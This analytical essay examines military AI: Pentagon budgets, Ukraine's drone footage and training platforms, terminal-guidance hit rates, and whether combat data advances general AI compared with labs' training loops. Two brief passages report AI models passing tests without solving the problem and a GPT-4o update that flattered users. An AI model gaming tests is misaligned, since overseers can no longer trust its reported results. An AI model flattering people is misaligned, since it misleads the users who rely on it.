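The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would raise total research and development funding from $210 billion in 2026 to $344 billion. Funding for basic research, which once supported much of academic AI, would fall from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion, spread across every field from materials to medicine. Classified research would grow from $37 billion to $59 billion, but the public budget doesn't break out how much of that is for AI.

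### Replicator and the difference between budgets and output

The Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. Two years later Replicator was far behind, and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025.

Defense One's account of Replicator's failure includes several problems that more money would not have solved. Some of the systems the programme considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Drones it chose had persistent technical faults and didn't work well with the military's existing command systems. They also cost too much and took too long to build in large numbers. The programme failed to acquire software that could direct a mixed swarm, so even working drones would have been hard to use together.

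Replicator never had its own budget line, so officials had to keep taking funds from other programmes, which annoyed Congress. The new group would at least fix that. It has also focused on software that can run on many kinds of cheap drone. Its staff test products alongside the companies that make them, and Hurst says they give the companies live feedback.

But Defense One points out that a group that managed $226 million last year doesn't have the contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend $54.6 billion. The Pentagon has already struggled to commit the defence money in the previous reconciliation bill, which Congress passed in 2025. Almost a year later, officials had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. They then hurried, and had committed $142 billion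 by the start of October, but billions were still uncommitted. Committing money means signing a contract or placing an order, so the equipment may arrive much later.

Companies also wait between paying for something and using it, but for much less time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware after delivery. By the end of that year it needed only weeks. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the Pentagon's, because CoreWeave counts from when the chips arrive. Even so, private spending probably turns into working compute much sooner than Pentagon spending does.

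### The competition for staff

Chips are of little use to an organisation that can't hire people who know how to train frontier models, and few people do. When Meta decided in late 2025 to catch up with the leading labs, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch. He also promised them some of the largest supplies of compute in the industry. Researchers who want to run big experiments have a reason to join a lab with that much compute, even if another employer pays well.

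The Pentagon designed its proposed 2027 pay raises to recruit and keep troops, and they would hardly affect the choice of an engineer with an offer from Meta. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon wants to raise basic pay by 7 percent for junior enlisted troops, 6 percent for senior enlisted troops and junior officers, and 5 percent for more senior officers. The proposal specified no raise for civilian employees, who got 1 percent in 2026 while the troops got 3.8 percent.

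A general pay scale and a story about one unusually aggressive company fit Michael's remark about inventors choosing industry, but they don't measure how many good researchers the military loses to companies. Some people will accept much lower pay to work on national defence, and the Pentagon can reach others by hiring contractors, who can set their own salaries. This helps the Pentagon build drones and adapt models, but is less likely to produce a team that can compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, because the contractors have to recruit from the same small group of people and usually can't offer them as much compute.

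## How armies in Ukraine and Russia improve AI from combat data

Ukraine and Russia collect drone video from a large conventional war every day, and their soldiers quickly find out which systems have stopped working. The Pentagon could buy as many chips as a leading lab, but it couldn't order four years of such video. The operational-edge view depends on how much software improves when developers retrain it on this material, and on how long the improvement lasts before the enemy counters it.

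### From drone video to new software

Drones record video, people label what it shows, developers train models on the labelled frames, and technicians load the new software onto drones. When the enemy adapts, the cycle starts again.

Recording footage takes the least effort. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the research organisation CNA, estimated that Ukraine had gathered about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024, as Macaulay reported in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (2026).

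The footage is a biased sample of the fighting. Ukraine awards its drone units points for kills, according to Army Technology, so they have more reason to document hits than misses. Drones also stop sending video when they lose their radio link, so the last seconds of a jammed attack may be missing.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes Avengers, a group of volunteers who later joined the team behind Delta, the system that gives the army a shared picture of the battlefield. In 2022 they labelled video from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few vehicles drove past the cameras, and the models became less useful. The new footage came from drones, which showed equipment from other angles and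 at many sizes and resolutions. A model's accuracy falls when the conditions it meets in use differ from its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

The defence ministry didn't have enough staff to label the drone video, so volunteers and private companies helped. Avengers wrote common standards for them, including for image resolution and season. The team also set aside images for testing. To test a model that looks for a certain Russian tank, for example, it uses pictures that weren't in the training data and show the tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net.

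A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that good data and labels matter far more than the quality of the model. If he is right, organised human labour matters at least as much as owning the footage. Russia has been worse at this. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, says it is still trying to develop a system like Delta. Its forces had also relied on Western servers and lacked enough storage of their own, so they had trouble keeping their drones' recordings.

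CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers usually start with open-source software and existing computer-vision models, which they fine-tune on small, carefully chosen sets of footage. They build several small models, each for one kind of drone or camera, because these have proved more accurate on drone video than a single comprehensive model. Small models also take less time to retrain. The CSIS findings are almost two years old, so they are weak evidence of how well today's frontier models would perform on the same footage.

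The best-documented example of quick updating is Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles by sound. Its AI came from Respeecher, a start-up that used to make artificial voices for Hollywood. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train a model, and then upgrades all the listening stations remotely. Drones are harder to update. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a target-recognition module that takes from several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone. Later changes to the software alone should be quicker, but drones scattered along the front lack the permanent connection that listening stations have.

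Russian countermeasures can be as crude as cages and improvised armour fitted to tanks, but a model trained on older images may no longer recognise the result as a tank, according to the research institute CEPA. Ukrainian executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to respond to an innovation and may now need as little as two or three days. These responses include new tactics as well as new equipment.

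All of this learning happens outside the drone, where people have to notice that a model is failing, choose new footage, label it and decide whether the new version is good enough. Any of these steps could delay an army by weeks, even if it has the best data.

### Training on data that developers can't copy

In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where companies can train and test military AI. Brave1 is a government programme that supports defence technology. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, Brave1's partners in the Dataroom include the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, which supplied the software. Ukrainian developers must pass a security check before using the platform.

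The Dataroom started with ordinary and thermal images of targets in the air, especially the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. Ruslan Prylypko, from the volunteer group that created Delta, told CEPA that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of tanks or trenches.

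A second platform, Avengers Labs, holds a broader collection of 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A company can request footage that matches its product's flight altitude, camera type or resolution. It then submits the code for training and testing its model, which runs on the ministry's platform. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the company can train on the footage but can't copy it.

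The ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). The delay makes the data less valuable, since older footage is less likely to show Russia's latest changes.

Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs in August 2026 (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026), and its defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 2026). Later that month, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it would merge Avengers Labs with the Brave1 Dataroom. By then, more than 130 companies were working in the Dataroom and had developed over 1,000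 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (*Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*). This is about eight models per company, and many are probably trial versions that never reached the front.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a more concrete result, an interceptor drone from a company in the Brave1 programme. The operator chooses a Shahed and gives the order to attack. The software then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, identifies it and tracks it. The ministry says this automates 95 percent of the process from launch to destruction, which is not a success rate. The company went from a prototype to successful use in combat in less than a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Belonging to Brave1 doesn't mean the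 company trained its software in the Dataroom, though.

Another interceptor, the P1-Sun Long, shows the loop more clearly. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) reports that its developers used more than 10,000 videos of other drones intercepting Shaheds, so one generation of weapons supplied the training data for the next. It also reports that the P1-Sun Long destroys Shaheds "nearly every time", which is hard to accept without a count of the failures.

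The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The 70 percent figure leaves out false alarms, and it isn't clear how the ministry counted the targets that the software missed. Still, a system that misses three targets in ten can save analysts a lot of work if they use it to decide which of thousands of videos to watch first.

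### How much terminal guidance raises the hit rate

The most common Ukrainian-built drones at the front are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using a live camera feed. Jamming often cuts the connection just before impact, because Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres.

Terminal guidance gets round jamming. A pilot using a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck in the picture while another flies the drone. The company's TFL-1 module can steer for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, so the pilot can lock on before the drone comes within range of the jammer.

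CSIS estimates that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If every launch has the same chance of hitting, a hit takes an average of about 6.7 drones at a 15 percent success rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, a unit would need 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one.

This widely cited estimate comes from CSIS interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. That is better evidence than one company's advertisement, but manufacturers had products to sell, and interviews are weaker evidence than a trial comparing the hit rates of drones with and without guidance against similar targets.

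The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap drones, but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. If guidance brings everyone to 70 or 80 percent, it multiplies a skilled operator's hits by between 1.4 and 2.7, rather than by five. CSIS describes drones with guidance as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits its own ranges only if the starting rate is close to 20 percent. Success also means only that the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily in a place that would destroy it.

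Other evidence supports this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media that his module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the cost. If so, it cuts the cost of each hit by at least 45 percent. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches all hit their targets. A system with a true hit rate of 75 percent would hit all ten only about one time in 18. But tests are usually easier than combat, so the result doesn't contradict CSIS.

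All of these figures compare drones with and without guidance, so they can't show how much combat data helped. Following a vehicle that a person has already marked is a fairly general skill. The American drone company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumers in 2014 and first used it to follow athletes. ZIR's developers trained their recognition model on publicly available data.

The higher hit rates are therefore good evidence for putting AI on drones, but they do little to show that only armies at war can build it. A proper test would compare two models on the same drone, one trained on last year's footage and the other on last month's. No such comparison appears to be public.

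### How quickly a model goes out of date

The value of retraining depends on the update cycle, the time from observing a problem in use to fielding a changed system. Suppose the enemy makes a change every eight weeks that renders the current model useless. An army with a two-week update cycle has an outdated model for two weeks after each change and a current one for the other six. With a half-year cycle, the model is always out of date, because the enemy has changed three more times before the update arrives.

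More speed brings diminishing gains. In the same example, cutting the cycle from eight weeks to two raises the share of time the model is current from zero to 75 percent. Cutting it to one week adds only 12.5 percentage points.

Real models rarely become useless suddenly. If new armour instead lowers a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 60, the army with the half-year cycle stays at 60 percent, while the one with the two-week cycle averages 75. That is still a useful advantage, but a slower developer could make up for it with a model that is more accurate on unfamiliar armour.

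There is little good evidence on how long real cycles are. CEPA says that innovation cycles at the front last months, or sometimes weeks. If Russia introduces a new type of drone every few months, Zvook's week of recording leaves its model current most of the time. Weekly updates can still be useful even though Russian forces may need only two or three days to answer a new Ukrainian system, because that response time is different from how often they introduce something new themselves.

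### The Lancet and the argument from constraint

Russia's best-known case of learning in combat is ZALA's Lancet, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can circle until it has a target and then dive into it. The Lancet often relies on another drone to find the target. In January 2026, for example, reconnaissance drones sent the coordinates of a German-made anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region, which a Lancet then destroyed.

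The defence analyst Branko Ruzic bases an argument on the Lancet in an August article for the US Army War College (Ruzic, *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, 2026). Sanctions limited Russia's access to advanced chips and manufacturing, so its engineers settled for a cheap weapon they could mass-produce and modify quickly. They used smuggled Nvidia modules for targeting. Operators reported problems directly to ZALA, whose engineers responded within weeks, and over time the Lancet gained better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video.

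Western armies, by contrast, can insist on reliability, documentation and long testing, and Ruzic says their programmes typically take five to ten years. He expects the side that adapts faster to beat the side with better technology. He thinks constraint helps innovation when it forces an army to make choices that a rich one could make voluntarily, as he believes China is doing, but he doesn't claim that poverty helps in itself.

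Ruzic's evidence for the Lancet's lethality is a count of about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024 and a hit rate of 77.7 percent, which he acknowledges is Russia's own claim. His notes point to LostArmour, an open-source tracker, and a news report by Army Recognition. A tracker can count only attacks that have been made public, and Russia has little reason to publish video of misses. If Russia launched twice as many Lancets as the tracker recorded and the extra ones all missed, the true rate would be 39 percent. The doubling is only an assumption, but Ruzic concedes that secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failures.

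His point about cost holds even if Russia overstates the Lancet's hit rate. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000. At the lower price, each hit costs about $39,000 if Russia's claim is true and about $77,000 if the real rate is half as high. Both figures are far below the value of an air-defence launcher, which is worth several million dollars.

An average hit rate can also hide wide variation between attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the share of Russia's Shahed-type drones that hit their targets fell to 5 percent in some very large or deep attacks and reached 66 percent on 9 August 2025. The size and depth of an attack can evidently affect the hit rate more than any recent software change.

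It is doubtful how much the Lancet relied on AI. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how automated it was and whether it could reliably recognise objects, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Combat footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not going after camouflaged targets. Better antennas and warheads make a weapon more dangerous without improving its AI, so the Lancet may be a better example of fast engineering than of fast machine learning.

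Ruzic also compares too few cases to separate the effects of constraint from those of war. Russia has faced both, while the Western procurement system he criticises has faced neither. Ukraine might help to separate them, but he treats it as a wartime exception rather than a fourth model. An example in his own article suggests that developers can move quickly without being short of money or good parts. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded the Bumblebee, a drone with autonomous terminal guidance. It had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and Russian specialists who examined captured ones praised the quality of the components.

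Shortages sometimes slowed Russia's learning. Its forces lacked storage for drone video, and Ruzic himself says interruptions in the supply of Western components disrupted production of the Lancet and lowered its quality. Ukraine stores data in clouds abroad and runs the Dataroom on an American company's software. Ukraine's speed seems to come more from extreme danger combined with good access to foreign technology than from scarcity.

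Two smaller problems weaken the advice he draws from this history. He says that ZALA responds to operators within weeks, but elsewhere that adversaries take six to 18 months to adapt. Both could be right if the first refers to a new antenna and the second to a new weapon, but they imply very different targets for the Pentagon. He also cites the Pentagon's failed Replicator programme as proof that the department can work quickly. His suggestion that armies should measure the cost of each confirmed effect is sensible whether or not constraints make armies more lethal.

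### Cable, cheap airframes and tactics

Ukraine counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, and drones now account for more than 80 percent of the enemy targets it confirms as destroyed, according to DroneXL (2026). AI does not explain most of this, because drones had become a major weapon before AI guidance was common. They were cheap and available in huge numbers, and soldiers could turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements, or about 0.5 percent, though the true number may have been much higher because some units may have acquired their own.

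Russia also found a simpler answer to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, sometimes for many kilometres, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers probably turned to cable to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts the share of drones on cable at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without a clear basis for the figures. If they are roughly right, a large part of both fleets avoids jamming without AI.

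Russian forces made further gains through tactics. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they began to attack supply roads persistently and at longer range. A Ukrainian serviceman reported that they hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, which was enough to make troops carry supplies in on foot. An army can do this with ordinary piloted drones if the drones fly far enough and commanders choose the right road.

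AI helps most when a cable or a better plan wouldn't, such as when the target is moving fast or the pilot is inexperienced. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. For an army short of people, the shorter training time may matter as much as the hit rate.

### How much people still steer

AI guidance spread to short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). There seems to be no public count of how many had it. In June 2026 the government was still trying to equip all front-line drones with computer vision "as quickly as possible" (Ministry of Defence of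 Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*), so some evidently had none.

Even on a drone with terminal guidance, a person usually does most of the flying, since the software takes over only for the last few hundred metres. The Lyutyi is a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. By contrast, CSIS found that it flew parts of its route by itself, while a person did most of the steering on the final approach. Analysts wrote a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission.

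In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of remote-controlled ground robots and FPV drones, and no infantry. Ukraine has since tested, in the same region, a Shahed interceptor that requires much less of its operator, who chooses the target and orders the attack.

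## Whether combat data helps build more general AI

Training on thousands of videos of Shahed drones makes an interceptor better at hitting them. For combat data to advance AI in general, some of what the software learns would also have to help with other tasks. This would have to happen on a large scale for war to produce better AI of every kind. Civilian labs have their own learning loop, based on code, mathematics and user feedback, and the resulting improvements don't carry over to every task either.

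### A vehicle detector on two fronts

Distribution shift is the main reason to doubt that learning from combat carries over easily. An army might train a vehicle detector on drone video from a front in open farmland, then move the drones to a front in forest. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of vehicles in the open and 50 percent of those under trees or nets. On the farmland front, nine in ten vehicles are in the open, so it finds 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent of them. In the forest, only three in ten are, so it finds 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 percent. The rate falls because more of the vehicles are hidden, though the model is unchanged and as accurate as before on each kind of picture.

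False alarms also become a bigger problem if vehicles are rarer in the forest. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a vehicle in 1 percent of empty frames, and vehicles appear in one frame in 20 on the farmland front but only one in 200 in the forest. In 10,000 farmland frames, it raises 430 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so 82 percent are correct. In 10,000 forest frames, it raises 31 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 24 percent are correct and soldiers have good reason to ignore them.

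Engineers can reduce both problems by fine-tuning the model on labelled forest frames, or by making it report a vehicle only when it is more certain, though it will then miss more of them. A harder problem arises when the same image starts to mean something else. If a certain white van nearly always belonged to civilians on the first front, but Russian troops use it to carry ammunition on the second, the old labels are wrong for the new front. More footage won't help until someone who knows the area labels it. The enemy also creates this problem deliberately, with inflatable decoys. A hospital's X-ray model may also encounter unfamiliar images, but nobody designs them to fool it.

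After retraining, the army's detector works in the forest. It may have become worse on farmland, because a network can get worse at old tasks when engineers train it only on new examples. Retraining every week on last week's footage keeps a model up to date but doesn't by itself make it general. To also work on fronts nobody has filmed, a detector needs training data from many landscapes, seasons and cameras.

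### CSET's four findings, six years later

In 2020, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, asked whether China's huge population and extensive surveillance gave it an advantage over the United States in military AI. Their paper, *Messier than Oil*, came to four main conclusions:

1. Comparing how much raw data two countries produce is too simple, because the value of data depends on the application.
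2. The country that first has data ready for experiments in a particular application has an advantage in that application. Ready data are stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and prepared for training.
3. Commercial data will matter less for AI in military operations. Military needs depend on the environment, and there is little ability to transfer commercial data or models.
4. New methods might make large collections of real-world data less important, though it was unclear whether these methods would suit military needs.

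The warning about raw data has held up well. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy. But the chief technology officer of the Navy's surface forces said the forces capture only "minuscule percentages" of it and so can't use it to train any model. Even if the Navy kept everything, someone would still have to label which radar returns were missiles and which were birds. Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames are more useful to a developer than a much larger stream of unstored sensor data.

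Ukraine's experience also supports the claim that being first with prepared data gives an advantage in a particular application. Developers in the Brave1 Dataroom could start training Shahed interceptors straight away because the thermal images were ready, but those images are of little use to a company that wants to detect landmines.

The claim about commercial technology now looks half right. Online shopping records still won't help anyone find artillery, but commercial models have transferred to military use much better than CSET expected. Examples include Ukraine's fine-tuned vision models and the use of Claude in the Maven Smart System.

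Combat data probably does little to improve a lab's general models, even though armies can gain a lot from using those models. When engineers fine-tune a general vision model on combat footage, the model already has most of the skills that would be useful elsewhere, such as recognising shapes. The footage adds knowledge of things like how a Russian launcher looks under a camouflage net in February, which hardly any civilian user needs.

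The forecast about new methods has come true for code and mathematics, where models can now generate much of their own practice material, but much less so for war.

### How hard Ukraine's data are to replace

A developer without access to Ukraine's footage could try other armies' recordings, exercises or synthetic (computer-generated) data instead. Steckler and Winter-Levy think none of these is good enough today. Besides their doubts about American and Israeli footage, they argue that no exercise or simulation can match the complexity of a live battlefield on this scale. Ukraine's recordings also show how targets try to escape, and people with combat experience have labelled the footage.

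Synthetic data work best when engineers know what they want to vary. A computer can show the same tank at a thousand angles, in snow or at dusk, far more cheaply than an army can film it, but it can't easily show a countermeasure that nobody has thought of yet. Rapid improvement in synthetic data therefore seems to seriously threaten the value of Ukraine's archive, though less so that of its newest footage.

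Battlefield data ages quickly, which limits Ukraine's advantage but, as Steckler and Winter-Levy point out, also gives partners a reason to stay. A foreign company that leaves keeps the model it has trained but loses the new footage needed to keep that model current. Some of the archive will stay useful longer than the rest. The outline of a T-72 tank hasn't changed much in decades, but crews have changed how they hide one from drones several times during this war. If the fighting stopped, the pictures of tanks would stay useful for years, while the record of jamming and evasion would soon describe methods that both sides had dropped.

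Data can be very hard to replace and still be useful for only a few purposes. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that a lack of combat data weakens frontier language models, which learned mostly from the open internet, when they are used to choose targets and support military decisions. They don't suggest that drone video would make a model better at chemistry or law.

The strongest argument that combat data has wider benefits concerns AI that controls machines in the physical world. Language models have had little training in this, while drones record what happens when something moves through wind, smoke and obstacles. But Steckler and Winter-Levy themselves point to German and Japanese manufacturers as another source of data for such AI. Cars and delivery drones also produce useful data, and their owners can collect it for decades without a war. Combat data may well help robots learn to cope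 with people who are trying to stop them, but it has no obvious advantage for teaching them household tasks such as folding laundry.

### Prediction, judgement and the trouble with war

Combat data would help more if they covered all of war, including commanders' decisions. The political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb doubt that the data can do this. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on those data, a judgement about which action best serves one's goals and values, and the action itself.

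An artillery unit might receive drone video of something under a tree, which software predicts has an 85 percent chance of being a rocket launcher. Even with that estimate, somebody must judge whether destroying the launcher is worth revealing the unit's position and perhaps killing people in the house next to it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that commercial machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it needs. Businesses often have both. A bank that predicts which loans will fail, for example, has records of millions of past loans and knows that it wants to be repaid. In war, good data may be scarce and commanders may disagree about their goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people, and to face considerable uncertainty and friction. The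 subtitle of an earlier version, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, calls human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. It can be a liability because an enemy has every reason to attack the things that an opponent's AI can't work without.

Brenner (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence agencies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. He argues that the data needed to avoid a surprise attack are often missing because of collection problems, secrecy rules, legal limits, data corruption and deliberate deception. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts, but not to eliminate surprise.

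Events since 2021 have contradicted Goldfarb and Lindsay in one part of war, terminal guidance, where data are plentiful and the goal is clear because a person has already marked the target. Ukraine even measures success by awarding points for confirmed kills, but the points are a poor guide to whether a strike was worth making. A unit could collect many points by destroying unimportant trucks while the enemy took the next town.

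Combat provides good data and clear goals for steering and recognition, but these are narrow skills. Planning a campaign takes much more general ability, and the data for it are the worst, which weakens the case that combat will lead to general AI. An army may fight dozens of major operations in a war, each in different circumstances, and nobody can rerun one with a different plan to see what would have happened.

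### The argument that agents learn most by acting

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make an argument that seems to favour armies. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Silver and Sutton argue that AI can't get far beyond human ability by imitating what people have written. They expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

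One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks whether a proof is correct.

If experience is the best source of further progress in AI, war could supply useful experience, because armies act all the time, the consequences are real, and the opponent keeps getting better. But Ukraine's AI mostly doesn't learn in the way that Silver and Sutton have in mind. People retrain its models between flights, and no drone tries out its own tactics, records the result and attacks differently the next day.

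The amount of experience is also small by comparison. Ukraine confirmed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, and at that rate it would take 122 years to reach 100 million. The real gap is smaller, because missed attacks would add to the total and a video contains much more information than a single score. But AlphaProof can also attempt the same theorem a thousand times and compare the results. Drone attacks can't be repeated under the same conditions, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

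Simulation is the obvious way round this. An army could let agents practise in a virtual battlefield and use real footage to make it more lifelike. The agents could make as many attempts as the army's computers allowed, but programmers would have to guess how the enemy would behave. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that earlier agents mastered games and other simulations with precise rewards, but not open-ended problems in the real world. Hitting a marked truck is more like those games than like running a war, because success is easy to define.

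Their argument therefore supports the labs more than the defence programmes, at least for now, because software agents can act on a computer millions of times a day and little is lost when they fail.

### How the labs' own loop works

Code is the clearest example of this process. A model receives a programming task and tests that a correct program must pass. It writes perhaps 16 versions. A computer runs the tests in seconds, and if three versions pass, training makes the model more likely to write programs like those three. For mathematics, the computer can compare the final answer with a known one or run a proof checker. People don't have to label anything between attempts, but they do have to design good tests, because models sometimes learn to pass a test without solving the problem.

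Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and labs train them largely with this kind of reinforcement learning. What a model learns on one problem can help with many others, because checking its steps and trying another approach are useful in almost any long task.

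Users give labs evidence about work that no program can check. When they reject an answer, rewrite their request or report a failure, the lab can turn the failure into a training task or a test for the next model. Soldiers give similar feedback when they tell an engineer that a drone keeps losing its target. But lawyers, teachers and accountants all use the same general model, so a lab learns about failures in far more kinds of work than a drone company does.

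User preferences can also mislead a lab. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In this respect a drone unit can have a clearer signal than a company with hundreds of millions of users, because whether a tank is burning doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

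The labs' engineers also use their models to build the next ones, and the models become more useful for this as they get better at programming. Tank-tracking software doesn't help engineers write a better tracker, however accurate it becomes. Defence programmes can get the same help by buying the labs' coding models, but only once the labs have released them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's agents were also unreliable on shorter tasks, and their performance varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from November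 showing that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

### METR's measure of general progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of how fast they are improving. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR has traditionally found it by fitting a curve of this form:

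p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 6.75 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

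The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. As METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of its method, a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and the model usually needs much less time than the person. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours.

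It is much less clear how far the gains extend beyond checkable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

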